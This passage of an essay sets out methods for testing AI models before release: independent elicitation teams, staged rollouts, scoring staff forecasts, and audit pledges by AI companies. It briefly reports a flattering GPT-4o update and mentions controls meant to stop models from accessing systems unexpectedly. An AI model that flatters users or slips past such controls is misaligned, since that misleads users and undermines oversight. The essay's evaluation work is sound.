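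### 7. Have a second team draw out the model's abilities

Newcomers show roughly what an ordinary user will get from a model. To estimate what an expert could get, the company gives the model to a second team that has not seen the first team's methods or scores, and asks that team to get the best result it can. The second team should have at least as much time and computing power as the first.

If the first team gets the model to price 40% of rooms correctly and the second gets 65%, the first team's elicitation gap was at least 25 percentage points. If both get 40%, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the teams work differently. If each team has a 60% chance of finding the best method and they work independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.4<sup>2</sup>). If the same people trained both teams, the chance may be barely above 60%. Even the UK's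 AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, kept using low token limits out of habit after newer models had made them misleading.

The second team can double the cost of a test, so a company will probably reserve it for abilities that seem close to a safety threshold. But the company would then be relying on the first team's scores to decide when to check the first team's work. To avoid this, it can also have the second team test a few low-scoring abilities chosen at random.

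### 8. Release in stages and watch use

After the tests, the company can release the model to small groups before larger ones and compare the forecasts with what people do. A simple rule shows how much each stage can reveal. If none of *n* users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. (At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is about 5%.)

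After a trial in which none of 1,000 users came to harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 people in a product with 100 million users. A second stage with 100,000 users and no harm would lower that limit to 3,000 people. These limits assume that the company notices every case and that early users resemble later ones, but neither is certain. Someone who plans to use the product for burglary is unlikely to volunteer for a trial, and dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop.

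The company should decide before each stage what result would stop the next one, since stopping will be harder once customers are waiting. Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy, particularly when they upload pictures of their homes. The approach works only if the company can withdraw the model, which it can't do after publishing the weights.

### 9. Score the forecasts

At the end, the company compares each forecast with what happened. Suppose the team behind the room-pricing feature has launched five features before.

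| Feature | Predicted monthly use | Actual monthly use | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| Slide design | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Receipt scanning | 10% | 15% | −5 points |
| Language practice | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| Bill reminders | 5% | 8% | −3 points |
| Average | 18% | 11% | 7 points |

The team now predicts that 25% of users will use room pricing each month. Its forecasts have been 7 points too high on average, so an obvious correction is to subtract 7, giving 18%. But that would make sense only if the team had been good at telling popular features from unpopular ones, and it wasn't. The straight line that best fits the five results is

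actual use = 11% + 0.02 × (predicted use − 18%)

A slope of 0.02 means that each extra point of predicted use went with only 0.02 points of extra actual use, rather than a full point, so the predictions contained almost no information about which features people would use more. For a prediction of 25%, the line gives 11% + 0.02 × 7 points, which is about 11%. On this record, the average use of past features is a better forecast than anything based on the team's prediction.

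A fairer check is to forecast each feature's use from only the other four features. The team's original predictions have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 11.7 points. Subtracting the average overestimate for the other four features leaves the error at 11.7 points. Replacing each prediction with the average use of the other four reduces it to 3 points.

Five cases prove very little, though. The standard formula gives a 95% range of about 0% to 22% for the new feature, so 18% would not be surprising. The team's apparent inability to rank features also depends on a single case, receipt scanning. Leaving it out raises the correlation between predicted and actual use from 0.09 to 0.94, although the forecast for room pricing stays at about 11%. The team might be very bad at ranking features, or it might be very good at it and have made one mistake, so the company would be wrong to stop listening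 to it.

The record also leaves out features that the company never launched. To find out whether it rejects good ideas, the company could offer a few rejected but harmless features to 1% of users.

Forecasting scores can mislead when people answer different questions. In his interview with Collier, Schwarz says that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on questions about the future of AI, but are much more accurate about the economy. A company that wants to know whose forecasts to trust should therefore compare people on the same questions. Calculating the scores is quick, but someone has to collect the results months after the launch, when most of the team has moved on to the next model.

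### Secrecy, delay and scarce experts

Companies don't want many people to know about unreleased models. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, described a similar problem with the company's former prediction market in an interview quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The questions Google most wanted answered were often about secrets such as planned acquisitions. Anyone who saw the market's estimate would have become an insider under financial rules.

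A small panel that has signed confidentiality agreements reduces this problem, and ten independent forecasters are enough to remove much of the noise. The company can also describe a feature without naming the model or its launch date, although forecasters who know less may be less accurate. It could also run an AI forecaster on its own computers. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), Schwarz reports that AI forecasters his company deployed in January 2024 outperformed most human traders in a play-money market, even though they used models that are now far out of date. But a developer's own model might share some of the developer's assumptions, so the company would need to score the model's forecasts too.

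Delay is a more serious objection, because a late release can cost the company money and deprive users of something valuable. The first five steps can fit into about a week, and the team can watch newcomers while other tests run. A second team and a staged release may take much longer. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost $2 million and has a 5% chance of revealing a fault that would cause $100 million of harm. The testing would prevent $5 million of harm on average, so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance is only 1%, the delay is not worthwhile, because the average falls to $1 million.

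The team may underestimate that chance. To guard against this, the company can set a minimum amount of testing for each type of model before anyone has worked on it.

Qualified outsiders are also scarce, particularly in dangerous subjects such as virology, where testers need to understand both the science and the model. Most of the steps don't need such people. Newcomers only have to be unfamiliar with the model, so a developer could recruit them from its own finance or catering staff. Colleagues from other teams can make forecasts. The developer can then save its experts for listing dangers and for the second team. It should also rotate them, because someone who tests every model will gradually become an insider.

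### Forecasts that managers ignore

A company may collect good forecasts and then do nothing with them. After Google's first prediction market closed, a group of employees started a new one, Gleangen, in 2020. By the end of 2021, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions on subjects such as COVID-19, engineering milestones and new technology.

Gleangen dealt with several problems that make forecasting hard inside a company. Any employee could propose a question, and moderators corrected the wording because most people write poor questions. Forecasters could give a range or say that the current estimate was too high or too low. They won play money and places on a leaderboard, and those with good records could make larger bets.

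Schwarz and Taylor, both then at Google, compared the prices on the first 200 questions about probabilities with the outcomes and judged the market "fairly accurate". Astral Codex Ten found it hard to tell from their graph whether the forecasts were overconfident or underconfident, but thought they had some consistent error.

Employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten had seen no sign that Google's executives paid much attention to Gleangen. Its most popular use seemed to be helping staff guess when they would have to return to the office. A summary of *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, a later essay on both markets, says that Gleangen produced plenty of predictions but that they were hard to turn into something decision-makers could use. Metaculus, a public forecasting site where Schwarz once worked, has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years,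 but he thinks they have also had minimal effect on institutions.

Yagudin and colleagues point out that a forecast is only as valuable as the improvement it brings to decisions. They add that managers may not notice an improvement of, say, 20%, so a company may drop a method that works. Prediction markets also tend to depend on a few enthusiasts. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended along with the company's collaboration with university researchers.

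A company can make forecasts harder to ignore by linking each one to a decision in advance. For the room-pricing model, the company might agree to run a full misuse trial if the median forecast is that more than 2% of users will upload photographs of other people's homes. If a team can't name any decision that a forecast would change, it shouldn't spend time collecting that forecast.

This gives people who want an early launch a reason to forecast 1.9%. If only someone outside the project knows who made each forecast, managers can't pressure individual forecasters, and the company can still score each person later. Managers can also break the agreement, so the board should receive the forecasts and thresholds at the same time as the managers.

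### Current practice and the audit pledges

AI developers and testing institutes already carry out some steps of this procedure, mostly the later ones. Anthropic uses outside partners for some of its tests. METR has examined the most capable internal models of four companies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has measured how results change with larger token budgets. OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced cyber functions of its model Astra to a limited group of testers first. Pre-release forecasts of how people will use a model are much harder to find.

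Outside checks may soon become more common in the United States. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that set no deadlines. In December, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce by that date how they will introduce internal controls. They agreed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for an independent committee of each company's board to meet by then to review compliance.

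According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges are still voluntary and no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditors may also face the problems that limit other evaluators, such as restricted access and a wish to be hired again.

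Even a diligent auditor could miss the errors that come from closeness. The planned controls are partly meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor can check whether a company has such controls and whether they work. But if the room-pricing model never breaks into any system, it could satisfy those controls while burglars use it to choose houses. Similarly, OpenAI ran its planned tests on the flattering update to GPT-4o, but none of them measured flattery.

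To find this kind of mistake, an auditor would have to examine how the company chose what to test. The auditor could ask for the list of capabilities the company considered, its reasons for dropping some, and the forecasts staff wrote before testing, then compare those forecasts with what people did with the model after release.
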